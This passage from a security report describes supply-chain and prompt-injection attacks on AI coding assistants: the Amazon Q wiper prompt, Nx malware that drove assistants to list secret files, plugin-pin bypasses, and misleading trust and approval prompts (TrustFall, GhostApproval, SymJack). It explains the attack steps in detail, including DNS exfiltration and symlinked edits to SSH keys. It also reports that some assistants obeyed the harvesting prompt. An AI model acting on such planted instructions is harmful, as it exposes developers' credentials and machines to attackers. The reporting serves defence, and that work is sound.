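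Weizman advises teams that use Codex or VS Code to list the projects they have marked as trusted and search the HTML files in them for the pattern described in Forever's write-up. That search might find a known attack, but it won't cover projects downloaded later. Until there are fixes, it is safer to open HTML files from unfamiliar projects in an ordinary browser, which still stops a local page from reading the rest of the disk.

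## Tampered software: Amazon Q Developer, the Nx packages and assistant plugins

In the cases so far, the attacker planted text or a project file and relied on the assistant or the editor to act on it. Changing the software that a developer installs is more direct, because the developer's machine runs that software. In July 2025 an intruder put a destructive instruction into an official release of Amazon Q Developer. A month later, malware in the Nx build tool used victims' assistants to search for secrets. Plugin4Shell, a flaw researchers disclosed in September 2026, let a plugin's owner replace code that a marketplace had already reviewed. Of these, only the Nx attack demonstrably harmed developers.

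### A destructive instruction in an official Amazon release

Amazon Q Developer is an assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and one version is an extension for VS Code. According to JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025), an intruder added a function to the extension that started Amazon's separate command-line assistant with a prompt to wipe the machine and delete the developer's cloud resources.

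AWS explained how the code got there in bulletin AWS-2025-015, AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025):

1. The extension's configuration for CodeBuild, AWS's automated build service, contained a GitHub token with inappropriately broad permissions.
2. The intruder got access to the token and used it to commit malicious code to the extension's public repository.
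3. The release process automatically included that commit in version 1.84.0.
4. A syntax error, meaning a mistake in how the code was written, stopped the malicious code from running on users' machines.
5. AWS revoked and replaced the credentials, removed the code and released version 1.85.0.

AWS also withdrew version 1.84.0 to prevent further installations. Existing copies still contained the malicious code, so AWS told customers to stop using them and to update any software derived from that version. It published a file hash that companies can use to find remaining copies.

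The Amazon Q Developer flaw received an identifier, CVE-2025-8217, even though the malicious code never ran. Docker's two Gordon flaws did not receive identifiers, although researchers had shown that attackers could exploit them.

### The intruder's account

SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) summarises an interview that the person who claimed responsibility gave to the news site 404 Media. The intruder submitted a pull request on 13 July and then, in their words, received "admin credentials on a silver platter". Version 1.84.0, released four days later, contained the prompt.

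This fits AWS's account reasonably well. Neither version explains exactly how the token leaked, but it may have happened through a pull request, which can start an automated build. If the build runs a stranger's code, that code can expose any credentials the build holds.

The two sides differ more on why nothing was deleted. The intruder claimed to have broken the wiper on purpose, as a warning, and to see whether AWS would publicly admit to poor security. AWS found a syntax error and didn't say whether it looked deliberate. Both accounts could be true, since adding a syntax error is an easy way to disable code. But someone whose attack had failed by accident would also have reason to call it a warning afterwards, and the published evidence doesn't show which happened.

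AWS was slow to describe the incident plainly. 404 Media published its article on the morning of 23 July, and AWS's bulletin followed that evening. In the first version, as SC Media quotes it, AWS said that someone had "attempted" a "potentially unapproved code modification". In the version updated two days later, AWS acknowledges that the malicious code went out to customers with the extension.

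### What the 964,000 installs mean

SC Media reports that the extension's page on Microsoft's marketplace showed more than 964,000 installs. That total counts installs since the extension first appeared there, including those from long before July 2025 and those by people who had stopped using it. AWS's bulletin doesn't give the number of installs for version 1.84.0, which was the latest release for at most six days before the bulletin appeared.

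AWS reported no damage to customers' machines or cloud accounts, based on its own inspection of the code. JFrog repeats this conclusion but doesn't report a separate test.

Even without the syntax error, the result would have varied between machines. The function required Amazon's command-line assistant, deleting cloud resources would have required working AWS credentials, and the model might have refused. But a destructive prompt in an official update can do serious harm even with a low success rate, and a developer could have received this one without opening an unfamiliar project.

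### Commands that Amazon Q ran without asking

In October 2025, AWS published another bulletin about Amazon Q Developer, this time about security flaws rather than tampering. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), numbered AWS-2025-019, responds to reports from the security blog Embrace The Red, which showed that indirect prompt injection could make Amazon Q run certain commands without asking for approval. Kiro, AWS's code editor, had a similar problem with its settings files.

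| Product and action | What could go wrong | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q running `find`, `grep` or `echo` | An outsider's commands run on the machine | Approval prompt from 17 July 2025 |
| Amazon Q running `ping` or `dig` | Data leaks through name lookups | Approval prompt from 29 July 2025 |
| Kiro changing its editor or MCP settings | An outsider's code runs on the machine | Approval prompt from 1 August 2025, in Supervised mode only |

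The `find` command in the first row, which Docker's sample rules also allow, can delete files and start another program. Like the other commands in that row, it looks harmless because people mostly use them to search for files and print text. AWS adds that invisible characters could disguise some of these commands.

The second row involves a less obvious way to send data out. Both `ping` and `dig` look up a domain name, and the lookup eventually reaches a server run by the domain's owner. If an attacker owns the domain, the model can add private data to the front of the name, and the attacker can read it in the server's log without any web page loading.

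These attacks needed an open chat session and a malicious file for the assistant to read, so a developer who worked only on trusted code was fairly safe. Avoiding untrusted files would not have protected developers from version 1.84.0 of the VS Code extension. An approval prompt in the extension might not have helped either, because the malicious function was part of the extension and called a different program.

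AWS fixed all three problems by 1 August but waited until 7 October to publish the bulletin, which lists no CVE. In 2026, Amazon Q had another fault of this kind, which let it write a file before the user could object. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* identifies it as CVE-2026-12958.

### How an attacker took over the Nx packages

Nx is an open-source tool that builds and tests large JavaScript projects, and developers install it about 6 million times a week. On 26 August 2025 an attacker published malicious versions of Nx and several related packages on npm. The project's advisory, which CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer emergency centre, republishes, traces the break-in to an automated check on the titles of pull requests:

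1. On 21 August the Nx team added a workflow that pasted each title into a shell command. A title containing a command of its own would therefore run on the build runner.
2. Somebody pointed this out on X that night. The team removed the workflow from the main branch the next day, but older branches still had it.
3. On 24 August the attacker opened a pull request with a command in its title, apparently aimed at one of those older branches. The workflow ran the command with write access to the repository.
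4. The command started the project's publishing workflow with altered code, which sent the attacker the token that Nx used to publish on npm.
5. Two days later the attacker used the token to upload the malicious packages.

No assistant played a part in any of this. It was an ordinary injection flaw of the kind that programmers know how to prevent.

In *S1ngularity*, the project's post-mortem, Strumpflohner adds that the malicious packages lacked a provenance signature, a record of which build produced a package. The missing signature is how the team noticed them, but npm still installed the packages because it doesn't require one.

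The malware was in a script that npm runs automatically when it installs a package. Some victims didn't use Nx in any of their projects but had Nx Console, a VS Code extension that downloaded the latest version of Nx just to check its version number. For them, opening the editor was enough to run the malware. The team released a version of the extension without that check the next morning.

npm removed the malicious versions of the main package after about four hours, according to the project's timeline. *s1ngularity* (Kurmi, 2025), written for the security firm StepSecurity, puts it at just over five. Two smaller packages stayed up until the next morning, nearly twelve hours after the attacker published them.

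### What the malware stole

The malware looked for cryptocurrency wallets, SSH keys, GitHub and npm tokens, and secrets in environment variables. It then used the victim's GitHub login to create a repository with `s1ngularity-repository` in its name and posted the stolen data there. Others could decode the data, and the repositories were public until GitHub began hiding them early on 27 August, so other criminals could also have copied the secrets.

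It also added a line to the files that run when a terminal opens. The line prompted for the user's password and, if the user entered it, shut the machine down.

The security firm GitGuardian found 1,346 of these repositories and 2,349 distinct secrets (The Hacker News, 2025). Most of the secrets were GitHub credentials. The rest included keys for AWS, databases and AI services such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

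Wiz gave a larger estimate of 2,180 exposed accounts and 7,200 exposed repositories over three phases, according to Digitpatrox's *AI-powered malware hit 2,180 GitHub accounts in “s1ngularity” attack*. Its repository count isn't comparable with GitGuardian's, because GitGuardian counted repositories that held stolen data. Many of the leaked secrets still worked when Wiz wrote its analysis, so the harm probably continued after npm had removed the packages.

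INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the compromise as CVE-2025-10894, with a severity score of 9.6 out of 10. Unlike most high-scoring entries in this field, it covers an attack that had many actual victims.

### How often the assistants complied

The malware checked whether the victim had a command-line assistant from Anthropic, Google or Amazon. If it found one, it started the assistant with a prompt and a setting that turned off approval requests. The malware did not need to exploit a flaw in the assistant, because auto-approve mode is a documented option that a program running under the developer's account can turn on.

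The version of the prompt in the advisory instructed the assistant to search the disk for configuration files and similar text files, write a list of their locations to a file, and leave their contents alone. The malware could then read the listed files and upload them.

GitGuardian found 366 infected systems on which the malware had targeted an assistant. On 95 of them, or 26%, the assistant wrote the list. Some of the other assistants refused because the request looked like an attempt to harvest credentials.

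GitGuardian suggests that many of the missing lists were refusals, but an assistant might also have produced no list because it was not logged in, ran out of time or misunderstood the task. Safety, a firm that specialises in open-source packages, tested the prompts in *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack* and found them not very effective. The results differed between Claude and Gemini, and between runs of the same prompt.

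The attacker seems to have adjusted the wording between versions of the malware. *The s1ngularity npm Attack* (2025), a personal blog post, describes three variants, the first of which searched for cryptocurrency wallets. The post attributes the changes to refusals. This is plausible because the attacker could see which uploads lacked a list. However, the attacker published all the versions within about two hours and may have been experimenting.

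### What the assistant added

Using AI assistants probably added little to the Nx attack. An ordinary program can search a disk for files by name and type, and it will do so on every machine, whereas an assistant may refuse. The malware already collected tokens and environment variables with its own code, so victims could still lose their most important credentials on the 271 systems where no file list appeared.

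Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* offers a better reason for an attacker to use an assistant. It compares the technique to "living off the land", in which intruders use trusted programs already on the machine. Security software may flag an unknown script that reads through a developer's home directory, but coding assistants do this routinely. None of the published analyses measures whether this helped the Nx malware avoid detection. The attacker doesn't seem to have cared much about staying hidden, given the public repositories and the line that shut down people's computers.

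Docker makes the related point that the assistant searched for files and the malware stole them, with no exploit needed and no sandbox to block access. Docker sells sandboxes, but this is fair. The description applies almost as well to the malware's own script, which had the same access to those files.

An assistant could be more useful to an attacker who let it use judgement. It could read internal documents and work out which of a company's systems matter, which is hard to do with a fixed search. The advisory's prompt prevented this by telling the assistant not to examine the files. Amazon Q's wiper prompt allowed a little more judgement, because the assistant had to work out the commands for whatever cloud resources each victim had.

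Attackers have kept using the technique despite its poor success rate. Pillar Security describes an intruder who took over a popular GitHub project in 2026 and published a malicious VS Code extension (CVE-2026-28353) designed to collect data through local coding agents.

Malware can also use an assistant to stay on a machine. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) reports that malware from the Shai-Hulud family has added commands to Claude Code's settings so that they run whenever a session starts. Removing the infected package leaves the commands in place, because the settings are stored elsewhere.

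Trent also relays a case that the security firm Mandiant reported in September 2026. An attacker hijacked an active assistant session at a software company, and the assistant recommended a poisoned Python package. Once installed, the package stole GitHub tokens and source code. The attacker then released a worm that spread to roughly 100 of the company's repositories. Trent's summary doesn't explain how the attacker got into the session. The assistant gave the attacker an advantage that a script could not, because developers expect an assistant to suggest packages and are more likely to install one on its advice than on a stranger's.

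### Plugin4Shell: a pinned version that the software didn't check

In the Nx attack, npm could have detected that the packages hadn't come from the project's normal build, but it installed them without requiring proof of their origin. Researchers at the security firm AIR found a similar weakness in how coding agents install plugins.

A plugin adds instructions, tools or programs to an assistant. An author could publish a harmless plugin and change it later, so marketplaces pin each plugin to a reviewed version. Git identifies every saved version (a commit) by a hash, a string of 40 characters calculated from its contents. If anyone changes the code, the hash changes. An assistant that installs the pinned commit should therefore get exactly the code that the marketplace reviewed.

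AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September 2026, reports that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested the pinned commit but never checked what they had received. Constantin (2026) explains in *Plugin4Shell* that a git branch, which is a separate line of development, can have a name that looks just like a commit hash. If a branch and a commit both match the request, git can choose the branch instead of the pinned commit.

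An attacker who controlled a plugin's repository could exploit this as follows:

1. The attacker submits a harmless update. The marketplace reviews it and pins its hash.
2. The attacker creates a branch whose name is that hash, puts different code in it and makes it the repository's default branch.
3. The assistant asks git for the pinned hash and gets the branch.
4. The assistant installs the attacker's code and reports that it installed the pinned version.

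The marketplace's review can't catch this, because the reviewers saw the real commit, which is harmless.

Gemini CLI had a different version of the fault. It fetched the right commit but referred to it by the label git uses for whatever it fetched last. An attacker could give a branch the same name as that label, and Gemini CLI would install the branch instead.

All four products need the same fix, which takes about one line of code. After git delivers the files, the assistant should compare their commit with the pinned hash and stop if they differ.

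### How many developers were exposed

The millions of affected agents in AIR's headline are an estimate of how many people use the products. An attacker could have reached fewer, because the developer needed a plugin from a repository that the attacker controlled. For three of the four products, the repository also had to be on a site that allows branch names resembling hashes. Bitbucket and servers that companies run themselves allow such names, but GitHub doesn't. AIR doesn't report how many plugins come from sites that allow them.

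AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because an installed plugin can update itself in the background. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) quotes the researchers as saying background updates are the default in Claude Code and Codex. They don't say this about Copilot or Gemini CLI, where the user may have to install or update the plugin first. Plugins also update only after the marketplace pins a new version, so the attacker has to get at least one more harmless change through review.

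An attacker could get control of a repository by publishing a useful plugin and waiting, or by taking over somebody else's. AIR says its earlier research shows that both methods are practical. In one experiment, its own malicious skill (a packaged set of instructions for an assistant) spread to more than 26,000 agents. It also identified 925 skills, used by 134,000 agents, whose repositories had been taken from their maintainers.

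AIR concludes that the chain is "proven end to end", which slightly overstates its evidence. It had working demonstrations against all four products, and separate evidence that people install malicious skills and that repositories change hands, but it doesn't report anyone combining these steps against a real user. AIR also sells a plugin marketplace and a filter, and says in its report that customers of both were safe.

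An official release of Amazon Q carried a malicious prompt more than a year before Plugin4Shell, so the researchers' description of Plugin4Shell as the "first supply chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem" is not clearly accurate. The claim is more defensible if it covers only plugin marketplaces.

### Two vendors fixed the flaw and two did not

AIR found the flaw in May 2026 and told the vendors in June. By the time it published, they had responded in quite different ways:

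| Product | Vendor's response | Who remained exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179 | Users of older versions |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 | Users of older versions |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix in the product | Users with plugins hosted outside GitHub |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned, because Google is retiring it | Anyone who installs or updates plugins with it |

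According to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, GitHub answered that its site already blocks branches and tags that imitate commit hashes. This protects plugins hosted on GitHub, which may be most of those that Copilot users install. The researchers replied that Copilot also accepts plugins from other sites. Their argument is better, because Microsoft could add the missing check with very little work and then wouldn't have to depend on the rules of someone else's server.

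Google advises people to move from Gemini CLI to Antigravity, its newer agent. According to Help Net Security, Antigravity doesn't have the pinning system that Plugin4Shell defeats. This attack is therefore impossible there, but developers who move won't have the protection pinning was supposed to give unless Antigravity provides it another way.

Claude Code and Codex users only need to update. A company that uses Copilot can restrict its plugins to those hosted on GitHub, which AIR concedes would block the branch-name version of the attack. The restriction wouldn't help with Gemini CLI, where it is safer to remove the plugins or stop using the program. Trent recommends turning off automatic plugin updates wherever an assistant doesn't verify them. That closes the zero-click route, but users then have to install security fixes by hand.

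### What a working pin leaves open

A correctly checked pin guarantees that the developer gets the code that somebody reviewed, but not that the review was good. Trent cites a study by the security firm Snyk in which about 13.4% of skills had at least one critical security issue, and a later analysis of nearly 100,000 skills that confirmed 157 as malicious, or about 0.16%. Snyk's figure includes careless mistakes such as exposed passwords, so the second figure is a better guide to how often a skill is an attack. It is a minimum, because researchers can only count the malicious skills they recognise.

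Skills are particularly hard to review because much of their content is ordinary prose. In its advice on securing Claude Code plugins, Red Hat (2026) notes that a skill's text becomes part of the model's instructions. A sentence in an otherwise useful skill can therefore direct the model to read sensitive files, and Red Hat considers skill text the one part of a plugin with no automated defence. AIShellJack's poisoned rule files worked in the same way.

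Some plugins also connect the assistant to an MCP server. The pin fixes the server's address, but whoever runs the server can change what it returns at any time, without a new commit for the marketplace to review or for the assistant to check against the pinned hash.

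## Trust and approval prompts that misinform the developer

Many vendors rely on asking the developer first. Docker made Gordon ask for confirmation before running a tool. Microsoft and Anthropic declined reports about their built-in browsers, arguing that the developer had already chosen to trust the project. Assistants ask either through a trust dialog, which appears when the developer first opens a folder and covers everything in it, or through an approval prompt, which covers a single tool call, such as an edit to one file. In 2026 researchers found trust dialogs that didn't mention the programs about to start, approval prompts that named the wrong file, and some products that changed the file before asking.

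### Programs that start when the developer trusts a folder

A project can include a `.mcp.json` file that lists the MCP servers its developers use, so that everyone who downloads the project gets the same tools. These servers can be programs on the developer's own machine, and the file contains the commands that start them, so whoever writes the file chooses programs that run on other people's machines.

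Utevsky, in *TrustFall*, published by the security firm Adversa AI on 7 May 2026, showed how an attacker could exploit this in four command-line assistants. In Claude Code, the attack worked as follows:

1. The developer downloads a stranger's project and starts Claude Code in its folder.
2. The trust dialog appears with "Yes, I trust this folder" already selected, and the developer presses Enter.
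3. Claude Code reads the project's settings, which approve the project's own MCP servers in advance.
4. Claude Code starts the server by running the attacker's command with the developer's full privileges.

The model plays no part in these steps, so its resistance to prompt injection makes no difference. The command can contain the whole attack, so a scanner has no separate script to find. Utevsky's demonstration for developers' machines only opens the calculator, and the report describes no attacks on real users.

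All four assistants start such servers once the developer accepts the dialog, but the dialogs differ:

| Assistant | Does the dialog mention MCP servers? | Does it list them? | Default answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Trust |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes, by name | Trust |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | No | No | Trust |

Gemini CLI's dialog is the most informative, but the attacker chooses the names it lists. Utevsky suggests ordinary names such as "linter" (a program that checks code for mistakes). A developer who sees that name still doesn't know what the program behind it will do. Showing the full command would be more useful, at least to someone who can read it.

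Before version 2.1, Claude Code's trust dialog warned that `.mcp.json` could run code, and the developer could trust the folder with MCP servers switched off. The newer dialog omits both the warning and that option. It asks, "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" and says that Claude Code will be able to read, edit and execute files "here", although an MCP server can also read the developer's SSH keys, cloud keys and other projects. Removing the option matters too, because people often open an unfamiliar project to have the assistant explain it.

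The code editor Zed instead starts every project in a restricted mode. The project's MCP servers and other helper programs don't run until the developer trusts the project. The developer still makes one decision about the whole project, but can read the files before making it.

Utevsky also found that Claude Code shows a second dialog, in red and with "No, exit" as the default, if a project's settings would turn on auto-approve mode. It shows no second dialog for a setting that approves the project's MCP servers, although a malicious server can do harm as soon as it starts. In auto-approve mode, the model would still have to take a harmful action. Anthropic replied that the two settings operate on different surfaces and that the red dialog is an extra layer of defence. But a developer who has seen the red warning might reasonably expect one for anything equally dangerous.

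According to Anthropic's documentation from November 2026, a downloaded project cannot approve its own MCP servers until the developer accepts the trust dialog. This implies that the project can still approve them after the developer accepts, which was Utevsky's complaint.

Developers can prevent this attack with a managed settings file, which overrides the project's settings and can block its MCP servers. Companies can install the same file on every machine. But Adversa's chief technology officer, Alex Polyakov, said in Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* that the firm hasn't often seen companies use such a secure configuration.

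### Automated runs without a trust dialog

Nobody is present on a build runner to answer a dialog, and Anthropic documents that Claude Code skips the trust check when it runs non-interactively. Its official GitHub Action, which runs Claude Code inside a project's automated workflows, also enables the project's MCP servers. An attacker therefore only needs to get a malicious `.mcp.json` into a branch that the workflow processes.

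Utevsky tested this on a repository that Adversa owned. Seconds after the workflow started, a collection server received all of the runner's environment variables, including a fake secret planted for the test. What a real attacker could steal would depend on which credentials the workflow gave the runner.

Anthropic's view that accepting the dialog amounts to consent is hard to apply here. Whoever set up the workflow came closest to consenting, but they couldn't have inspected a pull request that didn't exist yet. Utevsky advises running Claude Code only on branches that someone has reviewed, and requiring human review of any change to `.mcp.json`.

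### GhostApproval: the prompt named one file and the assistant changed another

Wiz's *GhostApproval*, published on 8 July 2026, showed that a symbolic link could make an approval prompt for a single edit display a misleading file name, even though such a prompt should be easier to judge than a dialog about a whole project.

Suppose a project contains a symbolic link named `project_settings.json` that points to `~/.ssh/authorized_keys`, the list of keys that may log in to the developer's machine. The README includes instructions for assistants to add a line to the settings during setup, and that line is the attacker's key. When the developer asks the assistant to set up the project, an approval prompt appears for an edit to `project_settings.json`. The developer approves it, the operating system follows the link, and the edit adds the attacker's key to the list.

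The attacker can then log in without a password if the machine accepts SSH connections from outside, which many laptops don't. In its test of the assistant Augment, Wiz also redirected an edit to `~/.zshrc`, which holds commands that run when a terminal opens, so the machine doesn't need to accept connections.

Wiz tried the technique on six assistants and found a version that worked on each. Their status on 8 July was:

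| Product | When it changed the file | Vendor's response | CVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | Before asking, then offered Undo | Fixed on 27 May | CVE-2026-12958 |
| Windsurf | Before asking, then offered Accept or Reject | Acknowledged the report, no fix announced | None |
| Augment | Without asking | Acknowledged the report, no fix announced | None |
| Cursor | After the user accepted an edit under the link's name | Fixed in version 3.0 | CVE-2026-50549 |
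| Google Antigravity | After the user approved the link's name | Fixed on 22 May | Google was considering one |
| Claude Code | After the user approved the link's name | Rejected the report, but newer versions warn the user | None |

So in three of the six products, the developer had no chance to refuse the edit. Undoing it afterwards may be too late, as with the settings files in Marzouk's attacks. Augment also followed links when reading files. When Wiz asked it about AWS keys in the project, it displayed the contents of a fake credentials file stored elsewhere on the machine.

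The official record of the Cursor flaw differs from Wiz's account. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-50549 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, Cursor did try to find the link's real target before writing. If it couldn't, for example because the target file didn't exist yet, it used the link's own path and wrote the file without showing an approval prompt. That is worse than Wiz's version, in which the user clicks Accept.

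In that record, GitHub rated the Cursor flaw 9.3 out of 10. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12958* (2026) gives the Amazon Q flaw 8.5 on the newer CVSS scale and 7.8 on the older one. These scores broadly support Wiz's ratings of critical and high. ITPro reports no evidence that anyone has used GhostApproval in a real attack.

In Claude Code, the model's reasoning identified the file as "a symbolic link to the Claude settings file", but the prompt showed only `project_settings.json`. The harness probably built the prompt from the tool call, which contained the link's name, so the user never saw the model's observation. A vendor can fix this without relying on the model by having the harness resolve the path through the operating system and display the actual target.

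### The same trick with a copy command

Fixing the assistant's editing tool isn't enough if the assistant can also change files through the shell, as *SymJack* (Utevsky, 2026) demonstrated six weeks before Wiz published. In that attack, the project's instruction file tells the assistant to copy a video into a documentation folder with the shell command `cp`. The "video" contains settings, and the destination is a link to the assistant's own configuration. The developer approves what looks like a routine file copy. When the assistant next starts, it reads the new configuration and runs the attacker's MCP server.

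The attack worked on Claude Code, Cursor, Copilot, Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity CLI, xAI's Grok Build and OpenAI's Codex. In most of these tools, the configuration file was inside the project, so a warning about changes outside the project would not have helped. Copilot has such a warning, but it didn't appear for this copy.

Anthropic tightened Claude Code's prompts in version 2.1.129. According to Utevsky's summary, that version shows the real destination, but in the detailed comparison, the new warning for the project's MCP file still gave the link's path. For a private SSH key, the only hint of the destination was the folder name `.ssh/` in a second option, to always allow access to that folder. A user who chose the default "Yes" could easily miss it.

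On 9 November 2026, Anthropic extended the path checks on `cp` and `mv` to cover the same commands when called by path, such as `/bin/cp`. Before that, an attacker could apparently have avoided some checks by calling the commands this way.

### A project that looks harmless until it runs

An approval prompt can be completely accurate and still fail to warn the developer. Hall and Engelbrecht (2026), in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, built a project to demonstrate this for 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding security flaws in AI products. They then asked Claude Code to get it running:

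1. Claude Code reads the setup notes and installs the required packages.
2. It tries to use the program, which stops with an error message recommending an initialisation command.
3. It runs that command, as many developers would.
4. The command starts a script that looks up a text record in DNS, the system that translates domain names into addresses.
5. The script runs the text in that record as a command, which gives the attacker control of a shell under the developer's account.

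The setup script prints only two lines, a message about initialising the platform and a message that the environment is ready. The attacker can change the DNS record at any time without editing the project, much as the attacker in Pillar's test of Gordon could rewrite the linked page.

Hall and Engelbrecht claim that no scanner would ever catch the attack and no human reviewer would ever see it. That is true of the final command, which isn't in the project, but the script contains a line that runs whatever a stranger's server returns. An experienced reviewer should object to that line even if the server currently returns something harmless, and a scanner could search for the same pattern.

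They write that nobody had to approve a suspicious command. Any approval prompt at the third step would have shown a routine initialisation command, and a developer who had just seen the error message would have had good reason to accept it. A developer following the instructions by hand could have fallen for the same trick, but with an assistant, anyone is even less likely to open the script before it runs.

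Hall and Engelbrecht want assistants to show everything a setup command will run, including the contents of scripts and anything those scripts download. Displaying a script is practical, but displaying what it downloads is harder because the assistant would have to fetch the text first, and the attacker could then return something different when the script requested it. The prompt could at least warn that the script runs downloaded code the assistant can't check in advance. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* also relays the advice to treat setup scripts in unfamiliar projects as untrusted, whatever the assistant recommends.

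### What the developer agreed to

Anthropic told Wiz that GhostApproval was outside its threat model (the set of attacks a product is supposed to withstand) because the developer had confirmed that they trusted the folder and then approved the edit. The company gave a similar answer about TrustFall, and its security documentation makes users responsible for reviewing commands and code before approving them.

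Other vendors responded to SymJack in similar ways. According to Utevsky, Google described it as users attacking themselves, while OpenAI called it theoretical and pointed out that the user approves the copy. Cursor declined the report because another researcher had already reported a problem with links. Anthropic also cited a rule in its bug-reporting programme that excludes links used to get around approval prompts. Utevsky thinks that rule was meant for shortcuts on a developer's own machine, not links planted by an attacker.

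A reasonable argument for Anthropic's position is that, as in the dispute over built-in browsers, the project's own code could do the same damage once the developer ran it. Making developers responsible once they trust a folder is also a clear rule, and Anthropic has fixed flaws that let projects act without that trust. In October 2025 it patched CVE-2025-59536, which let a project's MCP servers start before the trust dialog appeared. In March 2026 it patched CVE-2026-33068, which let a project's settings skip the dialog.

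Wiz responds that consent requires accurate information. A developer cannot make a sensible decision about a change to the list of SSH keys when the prompt shows `project_settings.json`. Wiz treats this as an open design question. It argues that most vendors chose to fix the problem, but its table shows fixes from only three of the six.

Wiz has the stronger argument about edits. If trusting a folder covered everything the assistant did afterwards, Claude Code would not need to prompt for approval of individual edits. It does so because the developer might want to refuse some of them, and the developer can't decide sensibly if the prompt names the wrong file.

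TrustFall is a less clear case, because the dialog does warn that Claude Code can execute files. But a developer could reasonably think this means the assistant may run the project's code when asked, not that a program will start immediately with access to the whole machine.

AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) covers the link flaw in Amazon Q and a second flaw, which let a malicious project run commands from its configuration files. Like TrustFall, the second flaw required the user to trust the project first, but AWS still gave it a CVE and fixed it.

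Anthropic rejected the reports but has changed the product. Wiz found that versions from 2.1.173 onwards identify a link's real target and warn users before writing to sensitive files. Anthropic says the warning for edits first shipped in version 2.1.32 on 5 February 2026, nine days before Wiz reported the problem, but Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected. The first warning may not have covered every link, but neither company explains the discrepancy.

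### How often developers catch a dangerous request

An accurate prompt helps only if the developer reads it. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from 93% in earlier company data quoted by Resilient Cyber. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes some of this to approval fatigue, where people stop paying close attention after many requests. The approval rate alone doesn't prove fatigue, since most requests are probably for safe commands.

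In a study by Anthropic, testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), according to a summary on the blog of Hyrax, a software vendor. The share they blocked fell from roughly 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier that Anthropic uses in auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89%).

Fatigue probably explains the decline, but even early in a session the testers approved about five in six dangerous commands. They may have found the danger hard to recognise, or they may have started out expecting to approve everything. Developers protecting their own keys might be more careful than testers. Anthropic also used these results to justify making auto mode the default, so an independent test would be useful.

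The study does not establish whether the classifier would catch an attack like GhostApproval. Like a person, a classifier shown only a link's name cannot tell where the link points.

Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before it starts work. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully and click through individual prompts reflexively. That may be right, though a developer can reject a plan for poor design without thinking about security.

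### What an adequate prompt would have to show

The trust dialog should list every program that will start, show its full command, and explain that these programs can reach files outside the folder. Utevsky recommends a separate dialog for MCP servers that defaults to refusal and requires a decision for each new server. The dialog also needs enough space to show the whole command. In DeepJack, a related attack, a command scrolled out of view in Cursor's installation dialog, so users could approve it without seeing all of it.

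Before the assistant writes an edit to disk, the approval prompt should show the file's real location and the proposed change. Wiz recommends an explicit warning if the location is outside the project. SymJack shows that edits to files controlling which programs run need a warning too, even inside the project. The same checks have to apply to shell commands that copy or move files.

In the SSH key example, an adequate prompt would tell the developer that the edit adds a line to `~/.ssh/authorized_keys`, outside the project, and that this lets whoever holds the new key log in to the machine. Most developers who had only asked for help setting up a project would probably refuse the edit if they read that.

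Maor Dokhanian, the Wiz researcher who found GhostApproval, recommends in IT Brew's *Coding assistants can be tricked by malicious symlinks* that developers use the strictest settings and audit everything the assistant does. This is sensible for unfamiliar projects, but stricter settings usually mean more prompts, and Anthropic's figures suggest that people pay less attention as prompts accumulate.

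Refusing some actions outright avoids that problem, and running the assistant in a sandbox can too. On 30 October 2026, Anthropic added a setting that makes Claude Code's file tools refuse to write outside the working folders, even in auto-approve mode. If the check follows links to their real targets, it would stop the attack in the SSH example without relying on the developer. It wouldn't stop SymJack, which uses a shell command and can target a file inside the project. On the same day, Anthropic changed the list of recently blocked actions so that users can't approve an action unless they can read it in full, even if the terminal window is just too short to show it all.

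Ten days later, Anthropic removed approval prompts for tool calls made by mods, a type of add-on that Claude can write itself. These calls skip the prompt even if the user has set a rule to ask first, but rules that forbid an action still apply.

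## Assistants that answer public issues inside build systems

Approval prompts need a person to read them, but many projects now run assistants unattended on build runners to sort issues (bug reports and requests) filed by the public or to review proposed changes. In August 2026 the security firm Novee Security showed how an attacker could use a single issue to make assistants from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI act against those companies' own repositories. Six months earlier, users of the coding assistant Cline had received a tampered release after its issue-sorting workflow exposed a publishing token.

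### Why projects automate this, and what changes

A popular project gets more issue reports than its maintainers can comfortably read. A language model can do much of the work of labeling them, spotting duplicates and asking for missing details. On GitHub, a project adds a workflow that starts the assistant whenever someone opens an issue.

Anyone with a free GitHub account can write the input to these assistants and decide when they read it, whereas an attacker targeting a developer's laptop has to wait for the developer to open a malicious project or page. As in TrustFall's automated variant, nobody is there to answer a permission prompt, so the vendor or the project has to decide in advance which tool calls to allow.

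A build runner may hold tokens that can change or publish the software, though it doesn't hold a developer's personal files. GitHub gives each job in a workflow a temporary token, and the workflow file sets its permissions. A token that can only read a public repository is nearly useless to a thief. A token with write access to issues can be used to label, comment on and close them, and one with write access to the repository's contents can be used to change the code. Workflows may also hold secrets that keep working after the job ends, such as the API key to which the model's use is billed or a token for publishing on npm.

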